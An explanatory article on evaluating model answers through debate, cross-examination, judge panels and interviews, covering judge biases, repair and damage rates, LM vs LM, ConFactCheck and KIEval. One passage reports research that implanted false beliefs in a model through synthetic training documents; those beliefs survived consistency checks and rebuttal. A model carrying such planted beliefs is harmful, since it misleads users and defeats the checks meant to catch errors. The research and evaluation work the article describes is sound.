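# Debate and interactive questioning between models as a way of evaluating answers

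## How a single-prompt judge works, and what a conversation can add

Free text is hard to grade because, unlike a multiple-choice test, a summary or a piece of advice has no answer key. Even when there is a right answer, someone may have to check pages of reasoning that lead to it. Human graders are slow and expensive, so since about 2023 researchers and companies have given much of the work to language models. A program puts a question and an answer into a prompt, and a model reads them and returns a score.

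Debate and interactive questioning replace that single reading with an exchange of messages between two or more models before the final score. One model may question the model that gave the answer, two may argue for rival answers in front of a third, or several may compare their scores and revise them. These methods are meant to expose flaws that a fluent answer hides, much as an oral examination can expose a student who has memorised an essay. But the extra messages cost money and can persuade a judge to abandon a correct view.

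The candidate answer is the answer being assessed, and the LLM judge is the large language model (LLM) that scores it. The verdict is the judge's output, either a number or a choice between answers. In static judging, the judge gives one verdict after one prompt. Interactive evaluation is any procedure in which models exchange messages before the verdict. The transcript is the record of those messages, and a round is one cycle in which each participant sends one message.

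### One prompt, one verdict

The method took shape in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared model verdicts with human ones. The paper describes single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one answer, and pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. Either can include a reference solution if one exists. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single scores can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift if the judge model changes.

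Single-prompt judges nearly all work the same way. A template supplies the criteria and the output format, and a program inserts the question and the answer. The judge usually writes a short explanation along with its verdict, and the program extracts the verdict. We can write the verdict as J(x, y), where x is the question and y is the candidate answer, or the pair of answers if the judge compares two. The judge can use only x, y and what it learnt during training.

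Take an invented example. A shop raises a price by 20% and later cuts it by 20%. How does the final price compare with the original? One candidate answer runs to three well-made paragraphs and explains that the changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The other reads, in full, "4% lower". The terse answer is right: 100 becomes 120, a fifth of 120 is 24, and that leaves 96. A judge that works through the sum will prefer it, but a judge that goes by the feel of the prose may not. (The strongest judges of 2026 would very likely get this one right. It stands in for harder questions, where the flaw is just as simple and much better hidden.)

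Zheng and colleagues found that model judges can be swayed by things other than an answer's quality. To test for position bias, they gave judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 returned the same verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. To test for length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding anything, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. The study left open whether judges favour their own outputs, a bias called self-preference. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

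Their test on mathematics is the closest to the price example. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve one elementary problem when given only the question, but the answers in the prompt misled it. Telling the judge to reason step by step cut the failures to 6 of 20, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

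### How reliable the judges of 2026 are

Position bias has shrunk a great deal. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran the same tests on five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They measured how many more verdicts changed when they introduced an irrelevant cue than when they repeated the same prompt. By this measure, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 judges, compared with 37 and 21 for the older two.

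Padding now counts against an answer, and all five 2026 judges rejected the better answer too often when it was the padded one. Such a judge might correctly choose the terse answer about the shop, but partly for the poor reason that it is terse. An emotional tone and invented citations swayed the newer judges about as much as the older ones. On pairs of maths and science answers that differ in clarity, the 2026 judges picked the better answer 94 to 98% of the time without cues and 77 to 84% with them. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since rewriting an answer in an angry or mournful tone can also make it less clear.

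Smaller and cheaper judges can be much more sensitive to the order in which answers appear. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models in March and April 2026. They presented each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's win rate was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also almost perfectly repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so getting the same verdict from repeated runs is no evidence that the verdict is sound.

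Studies seem to disagree about the effect of length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length difference and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge), whereas *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its models favoured longer answers and that Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. These findings can both be true, because the correlation over ordinary pairs may be near zero even if a judge reacts to deliberate padding. Norman and colleagues also used only one set of instructions. Self-preference is the least settled of the three biases. *Judging the Judges* reports that preferences for one model family over another vary and do not always match the judge's own family, while *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that read images as well as text tended to score their own outputs higher.

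Raw agreement rates can also overstate how good a judge is, because two raters who guess will agree fairly often. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is calculated as κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chat answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested. Its kappa was 0.511, and it matched the human label in 84.9% of cases where the human had a preference. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, kappas ranged from 0.271 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench,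 so a judge that matches human preferences may still be poor at identifying correct answers. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and those models might do better with it on.

A judge's reliability also depends on the question. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, had a model attempt each of 15,336 questions many times and then had a judge rank the attempts. On the questions where correct attempts were rarest, the judge ranked a correct attempt above a wrong one less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The judge's accuracy rose steeply as correct attempts became more common. The pattern held even when every ranking contained exactly two correct and six wrong attempts, so the proportion of correct attempts in the ranking was not the cause. When a model rarely gets a question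 right, its wrong answers also seem harder to tell from its right ones.

Correcting for position bias doesn't require a conversation, because a program can run the judge with the answers in both orders and call a tie when the verdicts differ. The case for asking questions is stronger for harder failures, where a judge can read a plausible wrong answer carefully and still miss the error.

### What a transcript can add

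Interactive evaluation gives the judge a transcript, T, so it returns J(x, y, T) instead of the J(x, y) of static judging. The transcript can improve the verdict in three ways.

One thing a conversation can add is new information. A judge can ask the model that wrote the long answer what an item priced at 100 costs after the rise, and then what 20% of that new price is. If it replies "120" and "24", its replies contradict its own conclusion, which the judge could not have discovered by rereading the three paragraphs. Another model can also supply facts that the judge never learnt, such as one about a medicine.

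T can also add computation. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so a judge that writes out 100, 120, 96 before its verdict does more than one that answers at once. The drop from 14 failures to 6 in the GPT-4 test fits this explanation.

A conversation can also show the judge where to look. In the shop example, the short question "Twenty per cent of which price?" points to the only step that matters. This saves the judge almost no work there, but in a forty-step proof with one bad step, a judge that knows where to look has a far easier job than one that must check all forty.

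These benefits differ in kind, and an argument from information theory shows how. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the Data Processing Inequality, a theorem about what happens when someone transforms data. Let Z be the truth about whether the candidate answer is correct. Suppose the judge, or an identical copy of it, writes T from x and y alone. Then T depends on Z only through x and y, and the theorem gives

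I(Z; T) ≤ I(Z; x, y),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It also follows that I(Z; x, y, T) = I(Z; x, y): adding such a transcript to the prompt leaves the total information about Z exactly where it was. Random sampling changes nothing here, because the dice know nothing about the shop.

Tran and Kiela make the same point in terms of errors. A judge that has the original context could imitate any method that decides from the messages, by writing those messages itself and applying the same rule. The lowest possible error rate from the full context is therefore never higher than the lowest possible rate from the messages. Their setting is question answering, but the reasoning also applies to judging. A judge that writes both sides of the argument about the shop works out a useful number, 96, but the question already implied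 it.

Self-written reasoning does help in practice, because the theorem describes an ideal reader who extracts everything from the prompt, and no existing judge does that. Tran and Kiela model this gap as a degraded context. If a model fails to use part of a long prompt, well-organised messages written from the full prompt may help it more than its own muddled reading. *PACE* (2026) states that the bound applies in practice only when the total budget of reasoning tokens (the word fragments a model generates while thinking) is fixed and the single model does not get worse as its context grows. Several models can also get round the bound when a task needs separate contexts, external tools or code execution.

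If a judge could have written the transcript alone, a judge that reads it should be compared with one that thinks for equally long without any conversation. Tran and Kiela ran that comparison on questions that require several linked facts. A single model with the whole thinking budget matched or beat five multi-agent designs, including debate, at every budget except the smallest.

If the other participant is a different model, T depends on that model's training as well as on x and y, so the equality above no longer holds. The transcript can then give the judge new information, but it can just as easily contain false information, and the judge has to tell the two apart.

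### Four forms of interactive evaluation

Procedures that go by the name of debate or discussion vary more than the names suggest. Four questions separate them.

| Form | Who speaks | What the score applies to | Can the candidate answer change? | What the final scorer sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-examination | An examiner and the model that gave the answer (the examinee) | The answer | No, though the examinee may contradict it | The original answer and the examinee's replies |
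| Interview | An examiner and the examinee | The model | Yes, after feedback | Each revised answer and the replies to follow-up questions |
| Debate | Advocates, each arguing for one candidate answer | The competing answers | No | The question, the answers and the arguments |
| Panel | Several LLM judges, sometimes with a critic | The answer or answers | No, but the judges' verdicts can | The answers and the other judges' verdicts and reasons |

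LM vs LM uses cross-examination to look for contradictions between a model's answer and its other claims. An interview has a wider aim. In *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), the examiner rewrites a benchmark question, partly to guard against benchmark leakage (the presence of test questions in a model's training data). The examiner then scores the reply, gives feedback without revealing the solution, and asks follow-up questions. The first score corresponds to static judging, and each later score includes the effect of revision.

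Suppose the model that wrote the long answer about the shop corrects itself to "4% lower" after a hint. An interviewer can fairly credit the model with responding to feedback, but the original answer is still wrong, and a procedure meant to judge that answer should reject it.

In a panel, judges can revise their verdicts after discussion, but the answers don't change. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, use a small panel adapted from ChatEval, a system in which judges discuss answers. One judge scores two answers, a critic encouraged by its instructions to disagree responds, and the judge keeps or revises its scores. The judge's last verdict counts. They call this a debate, but it is a panel because neither model has an answer to defend. In all four forms, the final scorer reads more text than a static judge would, so irrelevant earlier turns can also shift the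 verdict (context contamination).

### Measuring whether the talk helped

When a question has a known answer, the natural measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. Essays and advice usually have no known answer, so researchers compare the judge's scores with human scores. Spearman correlation compares the two rankings. It is 1 when judge and humans put the answers in the same order and −1 when the orders are reversed. RMSE (root mean square error) compares the scores themselves. It is the square root of the average squared gap between the judge's score and the human score on each answer. A judge that gives every answer one point more than the humans do has a Spearman correlation of 1 and an RMSE of 1 point, so it ranks well but its absolute scores cannot be trusted. Small systematic errors can affect rankings too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*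 (2025) showed that raw judge verdicts can rank a set of models differently from human votes, and that a small set of human-labelled examples can correct much of the error.

All of these give one number before the conversation and another after it. The difference shows only the net effect of interaction, which corrects some wrong verdicts and overturns some right ones. The repair rate r is the share of wrong first verdicts that interaction corrects, and the damage rate d is the share of right first verdicts that it overturns.

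Let p be the accuracy of the first verdicts. Of the right ones, a share 1 − d survives, which contributes p × (1 − d) to the final accuracy. Of the wrong ones, a share r becomes right, which contributes (1 − p) × r. Add the two and subtract the starting accuracy p:

net change = (1 − p) × r − p × d.

Reitich (2026) derives the same identity in *Correction and Corruption*, using the names correction and corruption, and stresses that it is exact bookkeeping, not an empirical model. It holds for any set of items, provided that each item's outcome is recorded before and after using the same rule of success.

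If p = 0.8, the repair rate is 30% and the damage rate is 10%, then out of 1,000 first verdicts, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Interaction repairs 60 of the wrong verdicts and damages 80 of the right ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, even though the repair rate is three times the damage rate, because there are four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

Rearranging the formula shows that interaction helps only if r is greater than d × p / (1 − p). The multiplier p / (1 − p) is 4 at an accuracy of 80% and 19 at 95%. A conversation that improves a mediocre judge can therefore harm a good one, even if r and d stay the same.

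Measured rates support this, though mostly from experiments in which a model revises an answer rather than a verdict. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked models grade-school maths problems and then asked them again. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers and changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, but because most of its answers were already right, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Llama3-8B-Instruct changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it corrected 44.9% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. The two rates also tended to rise together. When Yang and colleagues prompted the Llama model to look for faults, the average share of wrong answers it corrected across three datasets rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, and the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones rose from 9.1% to 32.2%.

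The errors that strong models still make may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found the lowest repair rate, 16.7%, in its most accurate model, which started at 94%. At those values, a damage rate of just 1.1% cancels the gain. The comparison covers only three models, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

Reitich's experiments show that how often a model corrects its wrong answers, and how often it abandons its right ones, depends heavily on which model's solutions it sees. He had each model solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again with the other model's worked solutions. With solutions from Mistral, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173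 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

More rounds do not necessarily make a judge more accurate. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that both rates stay constant from one round to the next, in which case accuracy moves towards r / (r + d) wherever it starts. With the rates from the worked case, that limit is 75%. A judge that starts at 80% falls to 78% after one round and 76.8% after two, while one that starts at 60% improves.

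Published results often omit how many right answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became right. Reitich cites a GPT-4 test in which one round of self-correction reduced the number of right answers from 191 of 200 to 183. The totals would be the same whether the model spoiled 8 right answers and fixed none of its errors, or spoiled 17 and fixed all 9.

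## Cross-examining the model that gave the answer

Cross-examination tests an answer by questioning the model that wrote it and checking whether its replies are consistent with that answer. The examiner, which also gives the verdict, can be a different model or a second copy of the same one. It doesn't need an answer key or search engine because it relies only on the original answer and the replies.

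### The argument from consistency

Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, took the idea of cross-examination from the courtroom, where a lawyer tries to draw a witness into contradicting earlier testimony. They assume that a false claim is likely to conflict with other things the model says, and that an examiner can ask questions that bring out the conflict and recognise it in the replies. If so, a conflict is evidence that the claim is wrong.

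A conflict is evidence against a claim only if true claims produce conflicts less often than false ones. A model that contradicts itself about everything will contradict its true claims too. A conflict also shows only that at least one of the two statements is false, not which one. In the shop example, the replies "120" and "24" were right and the long answer was wrong. But if the model had correctly answered "4% lower" and then made a mistake when asked for 20% of 120, the same test would have counted against a correct answer.

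### How LM vs LM works

The procedure has three stages. In the setup, a program gives the examiner the claim, asks it for questions that would help check the claim, and passes those questions to the examinee. In the follow-up stage, the examiner reads the replies and can ask more questions, for up to five turns. In the decision stage, the examiner calls the claim correct or incorrect. If it does neither, the program counts the claim as rejected.

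An early version of the paper illustrates this with the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, whether Hera has any connection with marriage, and whether other gods do. The examinee replies that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus, and that Hera is the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. The examiner asks for more about Hymenaeus and then rejects the claim. Repeating the original question exposed the error, and the other three initial questions added little.

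Cohen and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 questions from each of four question-answering datasets: LAMA (fill-in-the-blank facts), TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real user queries) and PopQA (including many obscure subjects). ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) examined its own claims and those of LLaMA-7B, and GPT-3 examined its own. Each examination took 6 to 7 questions on average.

They scored the examiner as a detector of false claims. Precision is the share of rejected claims that were false, recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. On PopQA, ChatGPT reached an F1 of 85.4 with a majority verdict from three examinations and 80.2 with a single examination. The better of two simple alternatives, telling the model to say "I don't know" if unsure, scored 65.2. The other, asking the model whether it was sure, had a recall of only 35.7%.

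These results show that cross-examination beat some methods that used very little computation, on models from 2023. Those methods did not let the model reason at length, so part of the gain may have come from extra computation rather than the questioning. This matters most when the examiner and examinee are the same model, because by Tran and Kiela's argument the examiner could then have written the whole transcript itself. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that further study is needed to learn whether the examiner uses the replies at all when it decides.

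They also tested the method on false claims they had deliberately made the models produce. With majority verdicts, ChatGPT rejected 87 to 98% of these and GPT-3 rejected 75 to 99%. But an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%, and examinations without a clear decision counted as rejections. In the main experiment, 9 to 15% of examinations ended without a clear decision.

### How much the follow-up questions added

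Cohen and colleagues also removed the follow-up stage and reported a large fall in GPT-3's performance, from 77.2 to 71.1 on TriviaQA and from 78.0 to 68.3 on Natural Questions. The higher number in each pair comes from a majority vote over three examinations, and the fall almost disappears when the comparison is with a single examination.

| GPT-3 examining itself (F1) | Majority of three | Single examination | Without follow-ups |
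|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 79.3 | 74.1 | 73.7 |
| TriviaQA | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.1 |
| Natural Questions | 78.0 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| PopQA | 76.4 | 72.2 | 68.3 |

The paper does not specify whether the last column comes from single examinations or from majorities. It probably comes from single examinations, because the three runs behind a majority differed through the random sampling of follow-up questions, and without follow-ups there would have been little variation for a vote to resolve. If so, follow-ups added 1.0 point on TriviaQA and 0.2 on Natural Questions. If the column does report majorities, the 6.1-point fall on TriviaQA reflects both the loss of the follow-ups and the loss of the variation that made voting useful.

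Across all three pairings of examiner and examinee, F1 scores for a single examination and the version without follow-ups differ by 0.2 to 4.3 points. The largest gap is doubtful because it depends on an F1 of 77.7 for ChatGPT on Natural Questions, but the precision and recall printed beside that score give about 74.7, which would reduce the gap to 1.3 points.

Follow-ups also helped the two examiners in different ways. Without them, GPT-3's precision fell on all four sets while its recall rose slightly on three, so the extra questions mostly kept it from rejecting true claims. ChatGPT's recall fell by about 2 to 4 points without them, so they helped it catch a few more false claims. For both examiners, the first batch of questions produced most of the benefit, and an evaluator short of money could skip the follow-ups and lose little.

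### What examiners ask

Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the transcripts, half of them from examinations that reached the right verdict, and sorted the questions by type.

| Type of question | Example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the claim | When did the first *Fast and Furious* film come out? | About 60% of examinations |
| Rephrasing an earlier question | Who wrote the screenplay for *Winner*? (asked twice in different words) | About half |
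| Checking an implication | Has Ben Affleck directed any films? (claim: he directed *The Town*) | 70% of the false claims GPT-3 caught, 87.5% of those ChatGPT caught |
| Breaking the claim into steps | How old is each of the Pevensie children in the Narnia book? (claim: Edmund is the second oldest) | About 75% of examinations by ChatGPT, 10% by GPT-3 |
| Asking for evidence | Is there any documentation that Bill Blake wrote *Cover Up*? | About 30% |

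A question is useful only if the reply probably depends on whether the claim is true. Affleck has directed several films, so the reply to that question would be "yes" even if someone else had directed *The Town*. Asking the children's ages is a much better test, because a model that knows them will put Susan second and contradict its own claim about Edmund. Asking for evidence is a weak test, because a model can invent a source as easily as a fact. Cohen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did better than GPT-3 because it more often used logical questions to check claims, though the two models differed in many other ways.

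Good questions are also hard to generate automatically. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) applied the approach to models' explanations of their answers, using follow-up questions meant to expose contradictions. Of the questions from its best system, built on Llama 3, 45% received the top mark from at least two evaluators and 30% were failures.

### False claims that fit together

A false claim is least likely to conflict with a model's other statements when the model has several false beliefs that agree with one another. Suppose the model in the shop example always calculates a percentage change from the original price. It would answer that an item priced at 100 costs 120 after the rise, and that the later cut takes off 20. Both answers fit the claim that the price ends where it started, and more questions of the same kind would only produce more answers that fit it.

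Cohen and colleagues found signs of this in their transcripts. The examinee had given at least one wrong reply in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, compared with about half of the cases where the examiner caught it. This makes sense, because a false claim can only clash with the truth if the examinee gets something else right. They suggest that when the examiner missed a false claim, the examinee may have held a large set of false facts that support one another.

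But the 80% figure counts wrong replies, which need not have agreed with the claim or with each other. In one of the paper's transcripts, for example, ChatGPT claims that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning it says that the shape has 8 faces, 12 edges and 8 vertices, with three edges meeting at each vertex. These numbers look consistent, and two separate tetrahedra would fit them all, but a single convex solid can't, because Euler's formula requires vertices − edges + faces to equal 2, and here the total is 4. ChatGPT also says that some of the vertices lie at the centres of the faces, which is a plainer contradiction. The examiner overlooked these conflicts and accepted the claim, so a better examiner could have caught the error.

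Cross-examination is harder when a model has been trained to treat a falsehood as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented a false statement as true and gave supporting background. One such statement was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained models also gave answers consistent with the falsehood when asked about its consequences, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery. Questions about its implications would therefore have exposed few contradictions.

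Slocum and colleagues then had Claude 4 Sonnet spend four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing that the implanted statement was false. Most of the statements survived, and the trained models often argued back with details from the synthetic documents. Statements that clashed with basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were more fragile. A model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. An examiner that asked both kinds of question would have exposed the contradiction.

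The experiment measured whether a model kept its belief, not whether an outside examiner would have reached the right verdict. A training set written around one falsehood is probably also more coherent than the mixture of sources behind an ordinary misconception. The experiment is still good evidence that a false belief can pass many consistency checks if the model has learnt enough to support it.

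Two changes to the procedure may help. One is to give the examinee outside information. When Cohen and colleagues gave GPT-3 three Wikipedia passages for each question in Natural Questions, the examiner's precision rose from 79.3% to 87.5%, while its recall fell from 76.8% to 75.7%. The other is to hide the claim from the examinee while it answers. In LM vs LM the examinee can see its earlier statements, which may make it more likely to repeat a mistake. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes Chain-of-Verification, a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, and answers those questions independently so that errors in the draft don't spread. This might catch a wrong guess, but it would miss a mistake that the model makes consistently.

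### True claims with bad support

The reverse error, rejecting a true claim, can happen when the model says something false in defending it. In the transcripts that Cohen and colleagues read, the examinee gave a wrong reply in about 14% of the cases where its claim was true, but in 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim.

A false reply need not count against a claim if it has no bearing on it. In one transcript, ChatGPT correctly names Lee Daniels as a producer of the film *Precious*, then wrongly adds that he won the Academy Award for Best Picture for it. The examiner still accepts the claim. A stricter procedure can reject a correct answer because of such a detail. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) describes ConFactCheck, a system that turns the names, numbers and other key facts in an answer into questions, puts them to a model and compares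 the replies with the original text. Asked which White House office building was once the State, War, and Navy Building, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but gave its date as 1952. Construction ran from 1871 to 1888, and ConFactCheck flagged the whole answer as false.

The flag is right if the task is to check every statement in the paragraph, but the date is irrelevant if the task is to grade the answer to the question. The same ambiguity affects one of the true claims that ChatGPT rejected in LM vs LM, that the Irish songwriter Ben Findon wrote "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". Under questioning, the examinee said that Findon was British and had two co-writers, and the examiner rejected the claim because he was only one of the writers. The researchers had labelled the claim correct, but the examiner's objection to the sentence as written was reasonable.

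### How much one contradiction should count

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. Let a be the share of true claims that produce a contradiction under questioning, and b the share of false claims that do. After a contradiction,

odds that the claim is true = previous odds × a / b.

As an invented example, suppose that 70% of a model's claims are true, and that questioning produces a contradiction for 20% of its true claims and 60% of its false ones. Of 1,000 claims, 700 are true and 140 of those produce a contradiction. The other 300 are false, and 180 of those produce one. Since 140 of the 320 contradictions involve true claims, a contradiction lowers the probability that a claim is true from 70% to about 44%. An examiner that rejected every claim with a contradiction would therefore be wrong in almost half of its rejections. If questioning produces no contradiction, the probability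 that the claim is true rises to about 82%.

Now suppose that the model's false beliefs are more consistent with each other, so that only 30% of its false claims produce a contradiction. A contradiction then lowers the probability that the claim is true from 70% to only 61%. A model that abandons correct answers under questioning would also weaken the evidence, because it would raise a, the share of true claims that produce a contradiction.

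A second contradiction counts in full only if it is independent of the first. With the original rates, two independent contradictions would lower the probability to about 21%. But if the examiner asks about the same mistaken fact twice in different words, the second contradiction adds almost no evidence.

The same calculation works for whole verdicts, using the rates reported in LM vs LM. When GPT-3 examined itself on TriviaQA, it rejected 64.6% of the false claims and 5.1% of the true ones, so it was about 13 times as likely to reject a false claim as a true one. On Natural Questions it rejected 66.6% of the false claims and 27.8% of the true ones, a ratio of only 2.4. If a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, a rejection lowers the chance that it is true to 7% on TriviaQA and 29% on Natural Questions. The F1 scores, 72.1 and 68.5, barely reflect this difference.

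### Asking again and asking something else

A simpler way to check consistency is to ask the original question many times, with some randomness in the model's output, and see whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, a well-known version, is based on the intuition that a model should keep repeating a fact it has learned, whereas invented answers tend to vary (*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, 2026). Another version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

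Resampling fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined errors that models repeated, in meaning if not in wording, in all 15 further samples. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors of other kinds, but these repeated errors did not become much rarer. The paper measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated errors. Having the model judge whether its own answer was true worked somewhat better on repeated errors, scoring 0.53 to 0.75.

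Cross-examination may catch these errors because it uses different questions. A model may repeat "eight vertices" every time and still contradict it in reply to a related question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a case where this should help. Llama 3.1 8B could state individual facts about scientists correctly but failed on questions that required combining two of them. On these questions, SelfCheckGPT scored an AUROC of 0.59 and semantic entropy 0.52. Asking about each fact separately would probably have produced replies that contradicted the wrong answers, although the comparison did not include cross-examination.

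Direct comparisons of targeted questions with resampling have given mixed results. Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck against SelfCheckGPT on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In the eight comparisons with SelfCheckGPT's strongest version, ConFactCheck did better in three, tied in one and did worse in four. However, it needed fewer model calls, averaging 3.8 per answer on Natural Questions compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT.

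Some of ConFactCheck's accuracy also came from a step that measures how confident the model is in each reply. Without that step, ConFactCheck beat SelfCheckGPT in only one of six comparisons and tied in two. On these short factual answers, asking about random words worked nearly as well as asking about names and dates. Both models are small and date from 2024, and stronger models may write better questions.

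An examiner from a different model family may help more than a better list of questions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen 2.5 14B always gave the same wrong answer. So they trained a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it read the answer, which improved detection of repeated errors for every model they tested. Their method involves no conversation, but their results suggest that a second copy of the examinee, which Cohen and colleagues used in two of their three pairings, is a poor choice of examiner for errors that the model makes every time.

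## Interviewing a model with follow-up questions

An interview scores a model by asking follow-up questions about its answer. Even when the answer is correct, the interviewer keeps asking questions to find out whether the model can explain it and adapt it to a new case. In LM vs LM, the examiner asks questions only to decide whether one claim is true.

Suppose a model correctly answers "4% lower" to the question about the shop. It may have worked out the answer or seen the puzzle and its solution in training. A static judge would give it full marks either way. An interviewer could ask why the final price is lower (the cut applies to the raised price), what happens if both changes are 30% (the price ends 9% lower, since 100 rises to 130 and falls to 91), and what cut would bring the price from 120 back to 100 (one sixth, since 20 is a sixth of 120). A model that had only memorised the answer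 might reply "4% lower" to the question about 30% as well. Good replies don't prove understanding, because a model can memorise explanations too, but it is unlikely to have memorised every variation.

Much of the interest in interviews comes from benchmark leakage, which can inflate a model's test scores. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data to check for it. (Context contamination is a separate problem that arises within a conversation.)

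### How KIEval runs an interview

*KIEval* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) divides the work among three roles. An interactor asks the questions, a candidate (the model being tested) replies, and an evaluator rates the replies. Because the interactor and evaluator are separate, researchers can have a second evaluator rate the same conversation.

The program first draws multiple-choice questions from a benchmark and keeps only those that the examining models answer correctly. The examinee picks an option. The interactor reads the question and the chosen option, then asks about the reasoning behind the choice. After each reply, the evaluator gives ratings from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, plus an overall rating, and the interactor then asks its next question. The evaluator can end the conversation early if the examinee goes off topic, repeats itself, returns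 nothing, breaks the rules or starts playing another role.

The interactor's instructions forbid teaching or commenting on the replies. They also say that the examinee's answer is probably wrong, whatever the answer was. This should lead to probing questions, but an examinee that backs down easily when challenged may lose marks for that rather than for not knowing the answer.

The final score is a weighted average of the ratings:

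score = Σ sᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−i/n),

where sᵢ is the rating in round i and n is the number of rounds. Over five rounds the weights are 0.819, 0.670, 0.549, 0.449 and 0.368, so the first round counts 2.2 times as much as the last. If an examinee gets ratings of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 8.87, the weights add up to 2.86, and the score is 3.11. The same ratings in reverse order give 2.48, although the plain average is 2.8 both times. (The published scores run on a scale where 100 is perfect.)

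The formula therefore gives a higher score to a model that starts well and then falters than to one that starts badly and recovers. That seems an odd choice for a method meant to get past memorised answers, because later questions may well be the furthest from the original one. On 100 conversations, however, the weighted scores matched human ratings slightly better than a plain average did, with a correlation of 0.768 compared with 0.730.

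### What KIEval's scores measure

Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 both to question the models and to evaluate their answers. They used 200 questions from each of five datasets, with at most five rounds per question. The interviews revealed differences between some models that ordinary test scores did not. On MMLU, a broad exam, Llama 2 70B was slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5 (61.8% against 58.2%), but its interview score was lower (89.6 against 96.2).

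The paper's best-known result is a correlation of 0.81 with human scores, compared with 0.52 for the single-prompt judge from MT-Bench. For this test, the researchers cut each of 100 conversations down to one round, and three of the paper's authors rated the replies. The result shows that GPT-4 rates a single reply much as those three people do, but the test did not address whether a five-round interview measures understanding.

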